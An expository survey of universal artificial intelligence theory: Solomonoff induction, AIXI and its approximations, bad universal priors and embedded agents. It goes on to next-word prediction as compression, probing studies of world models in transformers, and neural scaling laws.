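Every predictor that people can actually run fails on some computable sequences, so a cleverer method of universal prediction would not avoid the problem. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a short version of the argument, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any computable predictor, a program can generate a sequence by running the predictor at each step and outputting a bit to which it gives a probability of at most one half. The sequence is computable, but the predictor never learns it because it is wrong or undecided at every step.

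A program can still approach AIXI's choices as it gets more time, but it cannot determine how close it is. Hutter also defined a computable version, AIXI*tl*, which considers only programs up to length $l$ and running time $t$. It needs about $t\cdot2^l$ steps per cycle, and $2^l$ is already about $10^{30}$ when $l$ is 100 bits.

Supporters treat AIXI as a standard to approximate. Genewein and colleagues compare it to thermodynamics, which doesn't tell engineers how to build a modern engine. Sterkenburg doubts that the standard offers much guidance. Any practical predictor counts as an approximation of Solomonoff induction under some choice of reference machine and limits on computation. Every computable approximation also loses the universality that made the ideal attractive. Sterkenburg thinks this leaves little more than advice to consider as many hypotheses as possible.

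### The Monte-Carlo approximation

Veness and colleagues, including Hutter and David Silver (later the lead researcher on AlphaZero), showed that the theory could at least lead to a working design. They replaced the two parts that make AIXI impossible to run. For prediction they used context tree weighting, a data compression technique that mixes a very large class of simple models and gives more weight to smaller ones. Each model predicts the next bit from a limited number of recent bits. For planning they used Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures, and samples the promising ones more often. Their agent usually drew 500 samples per decision.

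They tested it in nine small domains:

- three mazes or grids, two of which give the agent no information about where it is;
- two versions of a problem in which a tiger is behind one door and gold behind another, and listening gives the right answer 85% of the time;
- noughts and crosses against an opponent that moves at random;
- rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always repeats rock after winning with it;
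- Kuhn poker, a game with three cards, against an opponent that plays a game-theoretic equilibrium strategy;
- a version of Pacman in which the agent sees only the walls around it and a few hints about food and ghosts.

The agent started without the rules of any game. It exchanged bits with each environment and learned from the rewards. Hutter reported that the same agent learned to play noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker and Pacman, and called this a practical breakthrough that had silenced the objection that the work was only theory.

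Handling such different problems with a single agent was a real achievement, but the method was far from universal. In Pacman, the agent's model used at most the last 96 bits. Each cycle took 26 bits, so the model covered less than four cycles and could not have learned a rule that depended on anything earlier. The agent also planned only four cycles ahead. People set the memory length and planning depth separately for each domain.

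Hutter wrote in 2012 that it would be sensational if one algorithm could learn hundreds of 1980s arcade games by trial and error, and thought a variant of this agent might do it. In 2015 DeepMind, which Legg had co-founded, published a method that learned 49 Atari games from the screen and the score. The method used a neural network and had no mixture over programs or search through possible futures. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that universal AI theory has arguably not been the main driver of modern AI.

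### Bad priors

Even with unlimited computing power, AIXI would depend on its reference machine, because the machine determines which programs are short. The effect on prediction is limited because any universal machine can run another's programs through an interpreter. Changing machines therefore adds at most the interpreter's length to the complexity of any source. A 1,000-bit interpreter raises the limit on total squared error by about 350.

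AIXI has no such protection. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that some choices make it behave terribly. A prior is the set of weights that an agent gives to the possible environments before it has seen anything. They constructed a "dogmatic" prior as follows:

1. Choose any computable way of behaving, such as doing nothing.
2. Define an environment that behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture of all environments as long as the agent does nothing. After any other action, the agent goes to "hell", where the reward is 0 for ever.
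3. Give this environment a weight of one half and multiply all the ordinary weights by $\varepsilon/2$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small number such as 0.01. Every computable environment still has some weight, so the prior still counts as universal.
4. As long as the agent does nothing, the threatening environment and the ordinary mixture predict exactly the same observations. No evidence can favour one over the other, and the threat keeps a probability of $1/(1+\varepsilon)$, or about 99%.
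5. Any other action has an expected value of at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, or about 0.0099. If doing nothing promises more than 0.01, AIXI does nothing.

AIXI calculates correctly here, but it never takes the action that would prove the threat false, so it never learns that the threat is false. A system that only predicts gets new data whatever it predicts, but an agent's beliefs affect which data it gets. With another dogmatic prior, AIXI could get only every third bit right in a game that rewards correct predictions, which is worse than tossing a coin.

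The result also undermines the measures by which AIXI had seemed optimal. If AIXI uses a dogmatic prior but the intelligence measure uses a different reference machine, AIXI can score close to the minimum. If the measure uses another machine, an agent that does nothing scores close to the maximum.

Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter later proved that every agent is Pareto optimal, including one with a dogmatic prior and one that acts at random. If two agents ever act differently, then for each of them there is a computable environment that rewards it from that point on and gives the other nothing.

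These priors are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call the machines behind them unnatural, but a natural machine is hard to define. A dogmatic machine can meet the requirement that it and some standard machine each be able to run the other's programs with a short interpreter. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, it needs only seven extra bits to run an ordinary program, and the interpreter in the other direction can also be short if the prescribed behaviour is as simple as doing nothing. The requirement also assumes that somebody has already chosen a good standard machine. In 2010 the physicist Markus Müller tried to identify natural machines by how easily machines simulate one another, but no stable ranking exists.

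More exploration would help. The average performance over time of Tor Lattimore's BayesExp agent, described in 2013, approaches the best possible whatever reference machine it uses, but the agent must sometimes take actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. To avoid both stubbornness and reckless experiments, a designer has to give the agent some reliable knowledge at the start, which AIXI was not supposed to need.

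### Agents inside their environment

AIXI considers only computable environments, but AIXI itself is not computable, so none of its hypotheses can describe a world that contains AIXI. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but isn't part of the game. A real machine is part of the world, so its processor can overheat, people can change its program, and other agents may try to predict what it will do.

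An obvious remedy is to have the agent predict its own actions along with everything else. Wyeth and Hutter tested this on an environment that returns each bit the agent chooses. For some sequences of actions, the universal predictor never reliably learns even this rule. Rescaling its probabilities so that they add up to 1 fixes the problem for all deterministic environments. The failure may not matter much in practice, because it requires an incomputable sequence of actions, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether the agent would ever choose one.

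Another approach uses reflective oracles, imaginary devices that answer questions about what programs will probably do, including programs that consult the oracle. An argument like Putnam's would normally lead to a contradiction, but the oracle avoids it by answering some questions at random. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses this device to solve the grain of truth problem in game theory, in which agents that learn about one another must each give some initial weight to what the others really do, even though the others are reasoning about them in the same way. A program can approach the oracle's answers in the limit, so the resulting agents are no harder to compute than AIXI, but they are not practical either.

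*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses the same device for agents that consider whole universes that include themselves. Such agents can make different choices from AIXI's. Suppose two identical agents must each decide whether to cooperate. Each would gain by refusing, whatever the other does, but both are better off if both cooperate than if both refuse. An agent will refuse if it treats its choice as independent of its copy's. An embedded agent cooperates because it takes its own choice as evidence of what its copy will do. Philosophers disagree about whether this is rational, so anyone who embeds the agent must also choose between decision theories, which AIXI's designers didn't have to do.

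Exhaustive search is less essential than AIXI's formula suggests. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes an agent called AIQI that neither models its environment nor plans ahead. It predicts the total reward that will follow each available action, then usually takes the action with the highest prediction and occasionally a random one. Kim and Lee proved that AIQI's performance eventually comes within any chosen margin of the best possible, provided its hypotheses include the true pattern of its own future rewards. AIXI lacks this property because it never acts at random. But the theorem compares AIQI with the best that any agent could do from the same position, so AIQI would still meet the standard if its random actions had already caused a disaster.

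If general intelligence depends mostly on prediction, better predictors might bring practical systems closer to universal AI. Genewein and colleagues think this gives some support to today's methods, since pretraining on internet text can be viewed as a limited approximation of universal prediction, but they call the arguments incomplete and inconclusive. Suwandi (2026) proves in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* that a close approximation can still fail badly on particular tasks. Suppose a learned predictor's training loss is only $\eta$ bits worse than the ideal. On some tasks of complexity $K$, its extra error can be of the order of $\kappa\,\eta\,2^{K}$, where $\kappa$ measures how much more often a situation arises from the agent's own choices than in the training data. With $\eta=0.001$ and $\kappa=1$, this is about 1 for a task of 10 bits and about 1,000 for one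 of 20 bits. The average over all tasks stays small because the prior gives these tasks so little weight. But an agent that plans with the predictor tends to choose actions whose results it overestimates, and these may be the ones that were rare in training.

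## Next-word prediction in language models

Nobody can run Solomonoff induction, but brains and language models also make predictions, and several researchers have argued that predicting well enough produces intelligence. They reason that predicting data very well requires understanding whatever produced them. Jeff Hawkins, an engineer and founder of the handheld-computer company Palm, applied this idea to the brain in *On Intelligence* (2004). He argued that the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, runs the same algorithm everywhere, storing sequences of patterns and using them to predict what comes next. For example, if someone's doorknob moved a few centimetres overnight, they would notice on reaching for it because what they felt would not match what their brain had predicted.

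The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle covers action as well. Free energy is

$$F=-\ln p(s)+D.$$

The first term is surprise, which is large if the brain's model gave the sensory input $s$ a low probability. $D$ measures how far the brain's guess about the causes of the input is from the best guess its model allows, and it is never negative. According to Friston, the brain can't calculate surprise directly, so it lowers $F$ instead. It can improve its guess or act to make the input fit the prediction, as when somebody who expects to be warm puts on a coat.

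Critics objected that an animal could avoid surprise by staying in a dark, silent room. Friston answered that animals expect food and movement, so such a room would soon surprise them. This answer works only because it puts the animal's goals into its expectations. Chen sees a similar gap in definitions of intelligence as predictive ability, and adds a separate ability to benefit from predictions.

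### The training objective

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point it gives a probability to every token that could come next, and training adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. The loss for a token with probability $p$ is again its surprise, $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a token with a probability of 1/8 has a loss of three bits.

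Suppose two models have read "She" and must predict the rest of "She locked the front door", one whole word at a time.

| Word | Weaker model | Bits | Stronger model | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| locked | 1/256 | 8 | 1/64 | 6 |
| the | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| front | 1/16 | 4 | 1/8 | 3 |
| door | 1/4 | 2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Total | | 15 | | 11 |

The weaker model averages 3.75 bits per word and the stronger one 2.75. A model that gave 50,000 words equal probabilities would average 15.6.

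These totals are also roughly the number of bits needed to store the sentence using each model. Arithmetic coding starts with the range of numbers from 0 to 1 and shrinks it at each word, in proportion to the word's probability. After four words, the stronger model's range is 1/2,048 wide, and it takes about 11 bits to specify a number inside it. Anyone with the same model can reverse the steps to recover the sentence from that number. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) point out in *Language Modeling Is Compression* that training a model to predict text is therefore the same as training it to compress text.

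*Llamazip* (2025) cites a result in which LLMZip, a compressor built on a language model, compressed a document to 0.84 bits per character. The document was probably not in the model's training data. At six characters per word, counting the space, 0.84 bits per character is about five bits per word, compared with 48 in ordinary storage.

### Sutskever's argument

Some people saw compression as a route to understanding before language models worked well. In *Notes on a New Philosophy of Empirical Science*, Burfoot (2011) proposed that researchers compete to compress huge databases. Burfoot argued that compressing English text would force them to discover how language works, and that the size of the compressed file would be an objective score.

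Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist, made the best-known version of the argument in March 2023, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4. In a conversation transcribed in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (Thompson, 2023), he asked Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, to imagine a detective novel with a complicated plot. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone and is about to name the culprit. To predict the name, a reader has to have followed the clues. Sutskever concluded that the better a network predicts the next word, the more it understands.

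He had believed this since OpenAI's early days. In 2017 his colleague Alec Radford and others trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, and found that one of its units tracked whether the review was favourable, although nobody had labelled the reviews.

The argument needs four premises:

1. Text contains information about the world that produced it, including people's thoughts and motives.
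2. The best possible predictor of text has to model the processes behind it.
3. Training with obtainable text and computing power gets close enough to the best possible predictor.
4. A system that has modelled those processes can act intelligently.

Text contains a great deal of information about the world, including things people learn by seeing. Sutskever pointed out that networks trained only on text had learned that red is closer to orange than to blue. He thought that such information enters text slowly. People hear perhaps a billion words in a lifetime, too few to learn these things without sight, but a model can be trained on trillions. Some knowledge, such as how hard to grip an egg, enters text even more slowly because few people have ever written it down.

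*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves the claim about the best possible predictor for worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them, such as a board game. If a model always identifies exactly which next moves are possible, it allows exactly the same sequences of moves as the world does. But a model can come very close to identifying the possible moves without learning anything about the world. In the paper's example, players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. A model that gives every column a probability of 1/7, whatever the board looks like, makes legal moves in more than 99% of positions.

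It is harder to say whether practical training gets close enough, because the loss is an average over all words. A mystery novel of 80,000 words, at five bits per word, has a total loss of 400,000 bits. If there are eight equally likely suspects, solving the crime reduces that by three bits, or less than 0.001%. A model could get the same reduction by guessing the least suspicious character, or by having read a review that gave away the ending. But the ability to follow a plot also helps predict many other words in the book and in millions of other books. Once a model has learned spelling and grammar, more of the remaining loss comes from things like plots. This makes it plausible that training will eventually teach a model to follow them, but it doesn't show how soon.

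Acting intelligently takes more than modelling the world. A model trained only to predict the next word continues a text in a likely way, and the likely continuation of a question on the internet may be a popular mistake. Sutskever told Huang that a model needed a second stage of training to become truthful and helpful. In Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever*, he also thought it quite likely that the existing approach would not be the final form of general AI. He was therefore claiming only that prediction provides the understanding.

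Patel suggested that a model trained to predict people might match them but never surpass them. Sutskever replied that a good enough predictor could work out what a person of exceptional insight would do, even if no such person existed. In 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, made the stronger argument that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. For example, someone can multiply two large prime numbers and write down the product followed by the primes. To predict the primes, a model would have to factor the product. So the objective doesn't limit a model to human ability, although it doesn't guarantee that training will go beyond it.

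Sutskever also made a simpler argument in a Stanford talk, published as Stanford eCorner's *Inside OpenAI* (2023). If artificial neurons are not very different from biological ones, a large network that guesses the next word really well may be doing something similar to what people do when they speak. This is only an analogy, because two systems can produce the same words by different processes. Several experiments have since tested whether language models and people use similar processes.

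### Language models as compressors

Delétang and colleagues, a group at Google DeepMind that included Hutter, tested language models as compressors. They gave Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, a gigabyte each of Wikipedia, small greyscale image patches and recorded speech, in pieces of 2,048 bytes. It compressed the text to 8.3% of its original size, compared with 32.3% for the common program gzip. Although it was trained almost entirely on text, it also compressed the images to 48.0%, against 58.5% for the PNG image format, and the speech to 21.0%, against 30.3% for the FLAC audio format. Chinchilla had to pick up the patterns in each piece as it went along. Small networks trained only on Wikipedia couldn't do this, and their compressed images took up more space than the originals.

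These figures leave out the model, which takes up 140 gigabytes. With the model included, the "compressed" images are 140 times the size of the originals. Chinchilla would have to compress nearly a terabyte of text to beat LZMA2, the best conventional program in the test. The model's size matters because Solomonoff induction counts the length of the program, so a huge model is a short explanation only if the data it explains is far larger.

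Later work narrowed the result for sound. Long, Novack and Donahue (2026), in *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio*, noted that earlier tests had used 8-bit recordings, whose quality is too poor for most purposes. They tested Llama 2, another model trained on text, on music, speech, birdsong and sound effects, mostly at higher quality. It beat FLAC in only one of twelve comparisons, on low-quality recordings of spoken digits. Networks they trained on audio beat FLAC at 8 and 16 bits but not at 24, perhaps because much of the extra detail is unpredictable noise.

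The best evidence for a link between compression and ability comes from comparing many models. In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured how well 31 language models compressed recent web pages, computer code and mathematics papers, and compared this with the models' scores on 12 tests. In each area, the correlation between bits per character and average score was about −0.95, so models that needed fewer bits scored higher, almost along a straight line. *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) found a logarithmic curve for code instead. *Information Capacity* (2025) uses the link to rate models by how well they compress text relative to the computation they use.

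The correlation is impressive, but it can't show that compression by itself produces the abilities, because all these models are large neural networks trained on similar data. Size and good data may improve both compression and the abilities. Gzip compresses many kinds of file quite well without understanding any of them. When Delétang and colleagues used it as a predictor to complete the missing halves of pictures, it produced mostly noise.

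### Bender and Koller on meaning

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning, because meaning connects words to something outside language. In their thought experiment, two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns to predict the replies. It then cuts the cable and impersonates one of the speakers. The octopus manages small talk, but when the other speaker is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon from sticks, it cannot help because it has never seen a bear or a stick.

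Bender and Koller's octopus argument resembles Harnad's symbol grounding problem but adds a prediction. They tried the bear question on OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2, and the answers were useless. Later models answer it sensibly. The octopus had only two people's messages to learn from, while language models are trained on many descriptions of bears, sticks and weapons. The relations between the words in those descriptions reflect many of the relations between the things.

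Bender and Koller could answer that the model still doesn't mean anything by its advice. If meaning requires a connection to the world that text can't supply, no answer to the bear question could prove them wrong. That may be a good account of meaning, but then it isn't an objection to general intelligence in the sense of acting well across many tasks. Many current models also learn from images, so the argument doesn't apply to them in its original form.

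### LeCun on compounding errors

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, objected that a language model builds each word on the words it has already produced. If each word has a probability $e$ of taking the answer off course, and these errors are independent and permanent, the probability that an answer of $n$ words is right is

$$(1-e)^n.$$

With an error rate of 1%, an answer of 500 words is fully right only 0.66% of the time.

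The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that errors are independent and permanent, and both assumptions are doubtful. Errors tend to cluster. If one answer in a hundred is wrong in every word and the rest are perfect, the error rate per word is still 1%, but 99% of the answers are right. Models can also often correct their errors. If a model corrects 99 out of every 100, the remaining error rate is 0.01% per word, and about 95% of 500-word answers are right.

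Errors accumulate in some systems. When Chinchilla completed pictures one pixel at a time, the results got worse the further it went. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in networks that predicted a planet's position as a continuous quantity, where small errors pushed each prediction further from the true orbit. Adding noise to the positions during training greatly reduced the problem, because the network learned to continue from slightly wrong inputs. Liu and colleagues also suggest that choosing from a fixed list of tokens corrects some errors, much like rounding to the nearest whole number.

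LeCun's formula therefore describes a real danger for systems that have never learned to recover from errors, but it doesn't establish a limit on next-word prediction. Language models can now carry out many long, complicated tasks without supervision, according to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article on the AI news site Transformer. LeCun still expects them to fall short of human-level AI. His alternative, JEPA, also learns by prediction, but it predicts an abstract summary of what comes next and leaves out details such as individual pixels.

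### Othello

Good predictions might also rest on a wrong model of the world. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues looked for a world model in a network that predicted moves in the board game Othello. Its training data contained only lists of moves from about 20 million randomly generated games, without the board or the rules, yet almost all the moves it predicted were legal. The researchers then trained a small second network, called a probe, to infer the state of each square from the first network's internal activity. At best the probe got about 2% of squares wrong, compared with about a quarter when it was used on an untrained network.

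A probe can find information that a network doesn't use. To rule this out, Li and colleagues changed the network's internal activity to represent a different board, and its predictions changed to moves that were legal on that board. This is good evidence that predicting moves had produced a working model of the game.

The results depended on the training games, though. Vafa and colleagues tested whether the network treated two openings the same way when they led to the same position. The version trained on random games usually did, but a version trained on real championship games usually did not. The championship version also failed as soon as they forced it to deviate from its chosen moves. Experts play only a small fraction of the legal moves, so their games reveal less about the rules.

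### New York routes

Vafa and colleagues ran a larger test on a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. They turned taxi journeys into lists that gave the origin and destination, followed by directions such as "north, east, east". They then trained transformers to predict the next direction. One transformer learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes on maps with altered distances, and a third from random wandering.

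| | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random routes |
|---|---|---|
| Next turn is legal | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| Probe finds the current intersection | 91% | 99% |
| Treats routes to the same place alike (perfect score: 1) | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Valid routes without detours | 99% | 99% |
| Valid routes with random detours at 1% of turns | 69% | 99% |
| Valid routes with random detours at 10% of turns | 8% | 100% |

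The first transformer found the true shortest route 97% of the time for journeys it had not seen. But when two partial routes to the same destination reached the same intersection, it usually treated different continuations as valid for each. The researchers also tried to draw the map implied by the routes of the transformer trained on random wandering. The map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. Adding random mistakes to correct routes at the transformer's error rate produced a much better map, so occasional mistakes don't explain the result.

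Training only on shortest routes teaches a model little about what to do after a wrong turn, so the training data explains some of the collapse in performance on detours. It doesn't explain the poor map of the transformer trained on random routes. That model handled detours well, yet it scored only 0.50 for consistency and its map made no sense. This suggests that a model can be quite useful without having a coherent map.

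### Planetary orbits

The astronomer Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' positions from ellipses without knowing about gravity. Isaac Newton's law of gravity explained the ellipses and much else, such as tides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested whether a transformer also goes from predicting orbits to learning the law behind them. They trained one with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predicted positions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the true ones.

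They then trained the model further on a small number of examples to predict the gravitational force on each planet. This should have been easy if the model already represented the masses and distances, but its predictions were poor. A program that searches for formulas found a different law in its predictions for each of five samples of solar systems. One law made the force depend on the cosine of the cosine of a mass, and none resembled Newton's law, in which the force is proportional to $m_1m_2/r^2$. The same procedure recovered Newton's law for a simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities.

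A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit in these simulations, so nobody could work out the force from the orbit alone. Vafa and colleagues therefore included two force values from each test orbit, which left only the distance to account for, but the transformer still failed.

They also gave three language models of the time (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, without saying that those values were forces. Most of the models' predictions of the force at the other positions were poor, although Newton's law of gravitation appears in many texts of the kind they learned from. The test was small, with only five solar systems, and newer models have since surpassed these three.

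Liu and colleagues investigated why the transformer failed. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate's range into 7,000 separate tokens, so the network had to learn that neighbouring tokens meant neighbouring places, and it did so only roughly. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added noise during training. Their network then learned Kepler's solution, fitting an ellipse to the past positions and continuing the curve. When they also limited it to the most recent positions, it could no longer fit the whole ellipse, and its internal activity came to represent Newton's forces.

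Prediction was still the only training goal, so the orbit results don't show that prediction cannot lead to the right physics. But the researchers knew that a planet's next position depends only on its last few, and they built this into the network. An ellipse is also a good model for predicting orbits. It fails only for questions about forces, and nothing in the original training required the network to learn about them.

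### What developers add

After pretraining, developers tune models using examples of good answers and reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that people prefer or that pass an automated check. Many systems also reason step by step before answering, search the web and run programs. Huang and colleagues tested only untuned models, because a tuned model no longer predicts text in general. Tuning can therefore make a model more useful but worse at prediction, which is hard to explain if usefulness is nothing but good prediction.

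In 2023 Sutskever said that the second stage of training taught a model how to behave rather than giving it new knowledge. That was a fair description of the first chatbots. According to Transformer's article, much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and using computers came from training on automatically checked tasks, but most of what models know still comes from pretraining.

Experiments have given conflicting results on whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities in language models or brings out existing ones. In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University compared models before and after this training. The trained models did better with one try per problem, but with hundreds of tries the original models solved at least as many problems. This suggests that the training had mainly made good answers more likely. The same year, researchers at Nvidia trained a model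 for much longer and reported that it solved some problems that the original model failed on every try.

The difference matters less in practice than it seems to. A model that solves a problem in 1% of its attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts, so in a sense it already has the ability. But a person or program still has to recognize the right answer among the 256.

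## Scale and the scaling hypothesis

The scaling hypothesis is the claim that making known kinds of language model larger, and training them on more text with more computing power, is enough to reach general intelligence. The essayist Gwern Branwen wrote the best-known version of it in 2020. Supporters often cite earlier arguments for the importance of computing power, but most of those were for weaker claims.

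### From raw power to "the game is over"

In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (1976), Hans Moravec, then a graduate student in robotics at Stanford, compared computers with nervous systems and concluded that computers of the day were about a million times too weak. He thought the shortage was distorting AI research and that engineers could close the gap in a decade. That would have required computing power to double every six months, which did not happen. Moravec called power an essential ingredient, meaning that it was necessary but not sufficient, and he sketched the hardware and software that might use it.

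Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, drew a broader conclusion from the history of AI in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers first built their own knowledge of the subject into their systems. This helped at once, but the gains levelled off, and methods that relied on more computation eventually overtook them. Because computing power gets steadily cheaper, Sutton advised researchers to favour search and learning, the general methods that can exploit it.

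The lesson compares kinds of method. It could be true even if general intelligence needed a dozen more inventions, as long as they were general. It also doesn't imply that any existing method is the right one to scale up. In a conversation with Patel in September 2025, Sutton doubted that language models were a good example of the lesson, because they depend on what people have written as well as on enormous amounts of computation. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them.

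The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within a week in *A Better Lesson* (2019). He pointed out that researchers were still building human knowledge into their systems. Designers of the convolutional networks that had transformed computer vision built in the assumption that an object is the same wherever it appears in the picture, so the networks didn't have to learn this. In 2020, Google researchers showed that a transformer with much less built-in knowledge could beat convolutional networks if it was first trained on about 300 million images. This result supports Sutton, although the method still relied on people to collect the images.

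Gwern's *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) was a response to OpenAI's GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. GPT-3 could often do a new task after seeing a few examples in its input, without further training. In the strong version of Gwern's hypothesis, once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can simply train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way for a network to do well on a large amount of varied data. The claim that scale is enough therefore depends on the search for an architecture being over.

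In May 2022 DeepMind introduced Gato, a single network with 1.2 billion weights that had learned 604 tasks, including playing Atari games, describing pictures and stacking blocks with a robot arm. It reached at least half of an expert's score on about 450 of them. Nando de Freitas, a research director at DeepMind, wrote on Twitter, "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" He then listed the remaining work, including making the models safer and more efficient and giving them smarter memory and more innovative data. Adding weights doesn't by itself produce smarter memory, so he was in effect conceding that more than scale was needed.

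### The scaling laws

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's loss to its size, its data and the computing power used in training. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers of many sizes at OpenAI, up to about 1.5 billion weights. If they kept model size and data in the right proportion, the loss $L$ fell with computing power $C$ roughly as

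$$L(C)=\left(\frac{C_0}{C}\right)^{0.05},$$

where $C_0$ is a fitted constant. On a graph with logarithmic scales, this is a straight line. Ten times the computing power multiplies the loss by $10^{-0.05}$, or 0.89, which is a cut of 11%. To halve the loss takes $2^{1/0.05}=2^{20}$ times the computing power, about a million.

| Computing power | Loss, compared with the start |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 89% |
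| 100 times | 79% |
| 1,000 times | 71% |
| 1,000,000 times | 50% |

The returns are therefore poor but predictable. A laboratory can train a series of small models and extrapolate from their results to estimate how well a very expensive model will perform before paying for it. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI reported accurately predicting GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

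Kaplan and colleagues also recommended using ten times the computing power to train a model about five times as large on less than twice as much text. Other laboratories followed this advice. DeepMind, for example, trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion weights, on only 300 billion tokens.

Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, showed that this advice was wrong. After training more than 400 models at DeepMind, they concluded that size and data should grow at the same rate, with about 20 tokens for each weight. They blamed the earlier result partly on a training schedule that Kaplan's team had not adjusted to the length of each run, which made shorter runs, on less text, look less effective than they could have been. One of their fits, for a model with $N$ weights trained on $D$ tokens, was

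$$L(N,D)=1.69+\frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}}+\frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}.$$

The loss is in nats, which are like bits but use natural logarithms (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The second term is the loss from having too few weights, and the third is the loss from having too little data. To test the formula, they trained Chinchilla with about the same computing power as Gopher. Delétang and colleagues later used Chinchilla as a compressor.

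| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Loss from limited size | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Loss from limited data | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Total, including the constant 1.69 | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Almost all of Gopher's avoidable loss came from a shortage of training text. Chinchilla, with a quarter of the weights, scored about seven percentage points higher on a large test of school and professional subjects. Researchers at Epoch AI, an organization that tracks AI progress, later found mistakes in this fit and published different constants, but even with those constants, Gopher was trained on too little text.

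The constant 1.69 represents the part of the text that no model could predict, such as which of two equally good words a writer picked. If this value is right, no amount of computing power could halve Chinchilla's loss, although under the 2020 formula a millionfold increase would be enough. Kaplan's team knew that their straight line would have to bend at some point. Scaling laws summarize the models that people have trained so far, and within two years better experiments had changed both the shape of this one and the practical advice based on it.

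### Why a law about loss is not a law about abilities

Loss is an average over all the tokens in a particular body of text, but people care about a few abilities that may affect only a small share of those tokens. A steady fall in loss can also produce a sudden jump in an ability. Suppose a calculation has 20 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes correctly 12% of the time. At 95% per step the figure is 36%, and at 99% it is 82%. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) used this kind of reasoning in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* to explain why some abilities had seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. Their explanation makes the jumps less mysterious, but a person who needs the whole calculation still sees one and can't tell from the loss curve when it will come.

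OpenAI could predict GPT-4's loss and its success rate on a set of programming problems, but wrote that some abilities remained hard to predict. In one test, which involved judging whether a bet had been wise regardless of how it turned out, larger models had been getting worse until GPT-4 reversed the trend. Yudkowsky similarly remarked in November 2026, about OpenAI's newly published loss figures, that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

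The formula also depends on which text researchers use to measure the model's predictions. A model can improve at predicting gossip, advertisements and forum posts without getting much better at proving theorems, because few web pages contain proofs. Developers therefore change the training text to include more examples of what they want a model to do, which can improve its abilities without making it larger.

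### What scaling requires

Making a network larger often makes it worse. In 2015 Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft found that an ordinary image-recognition network with 56 layers made more errors than one with 20, even on the images it had trained on. The deeper network could represent everything the shallower one could, but gradient descent failed to find weights that performed as well. The researchers added connections that let each group of layers correct its input instead of replacing it, and then successfully trained networks with 152 layers. Today's language models use the same kind of connections.

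Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, draw on an August 2026 essay by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who treats architecture research as the removal of obstacles to scaling. As models, training runs and clusters of processors grow, the numbers inside a network may explode or shrink to nothing, memory may run out, or training may become too slow to be practical. In Millidge's view, many inventions were valuable mainly because they made it possible to use more computing power.

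Several conditions have to hold together before extra computing power helps:

- The training goal must have no cheap shortcut. Next-word prediction is a good goal in this respect, because a model can lower its loss only by predicting better.
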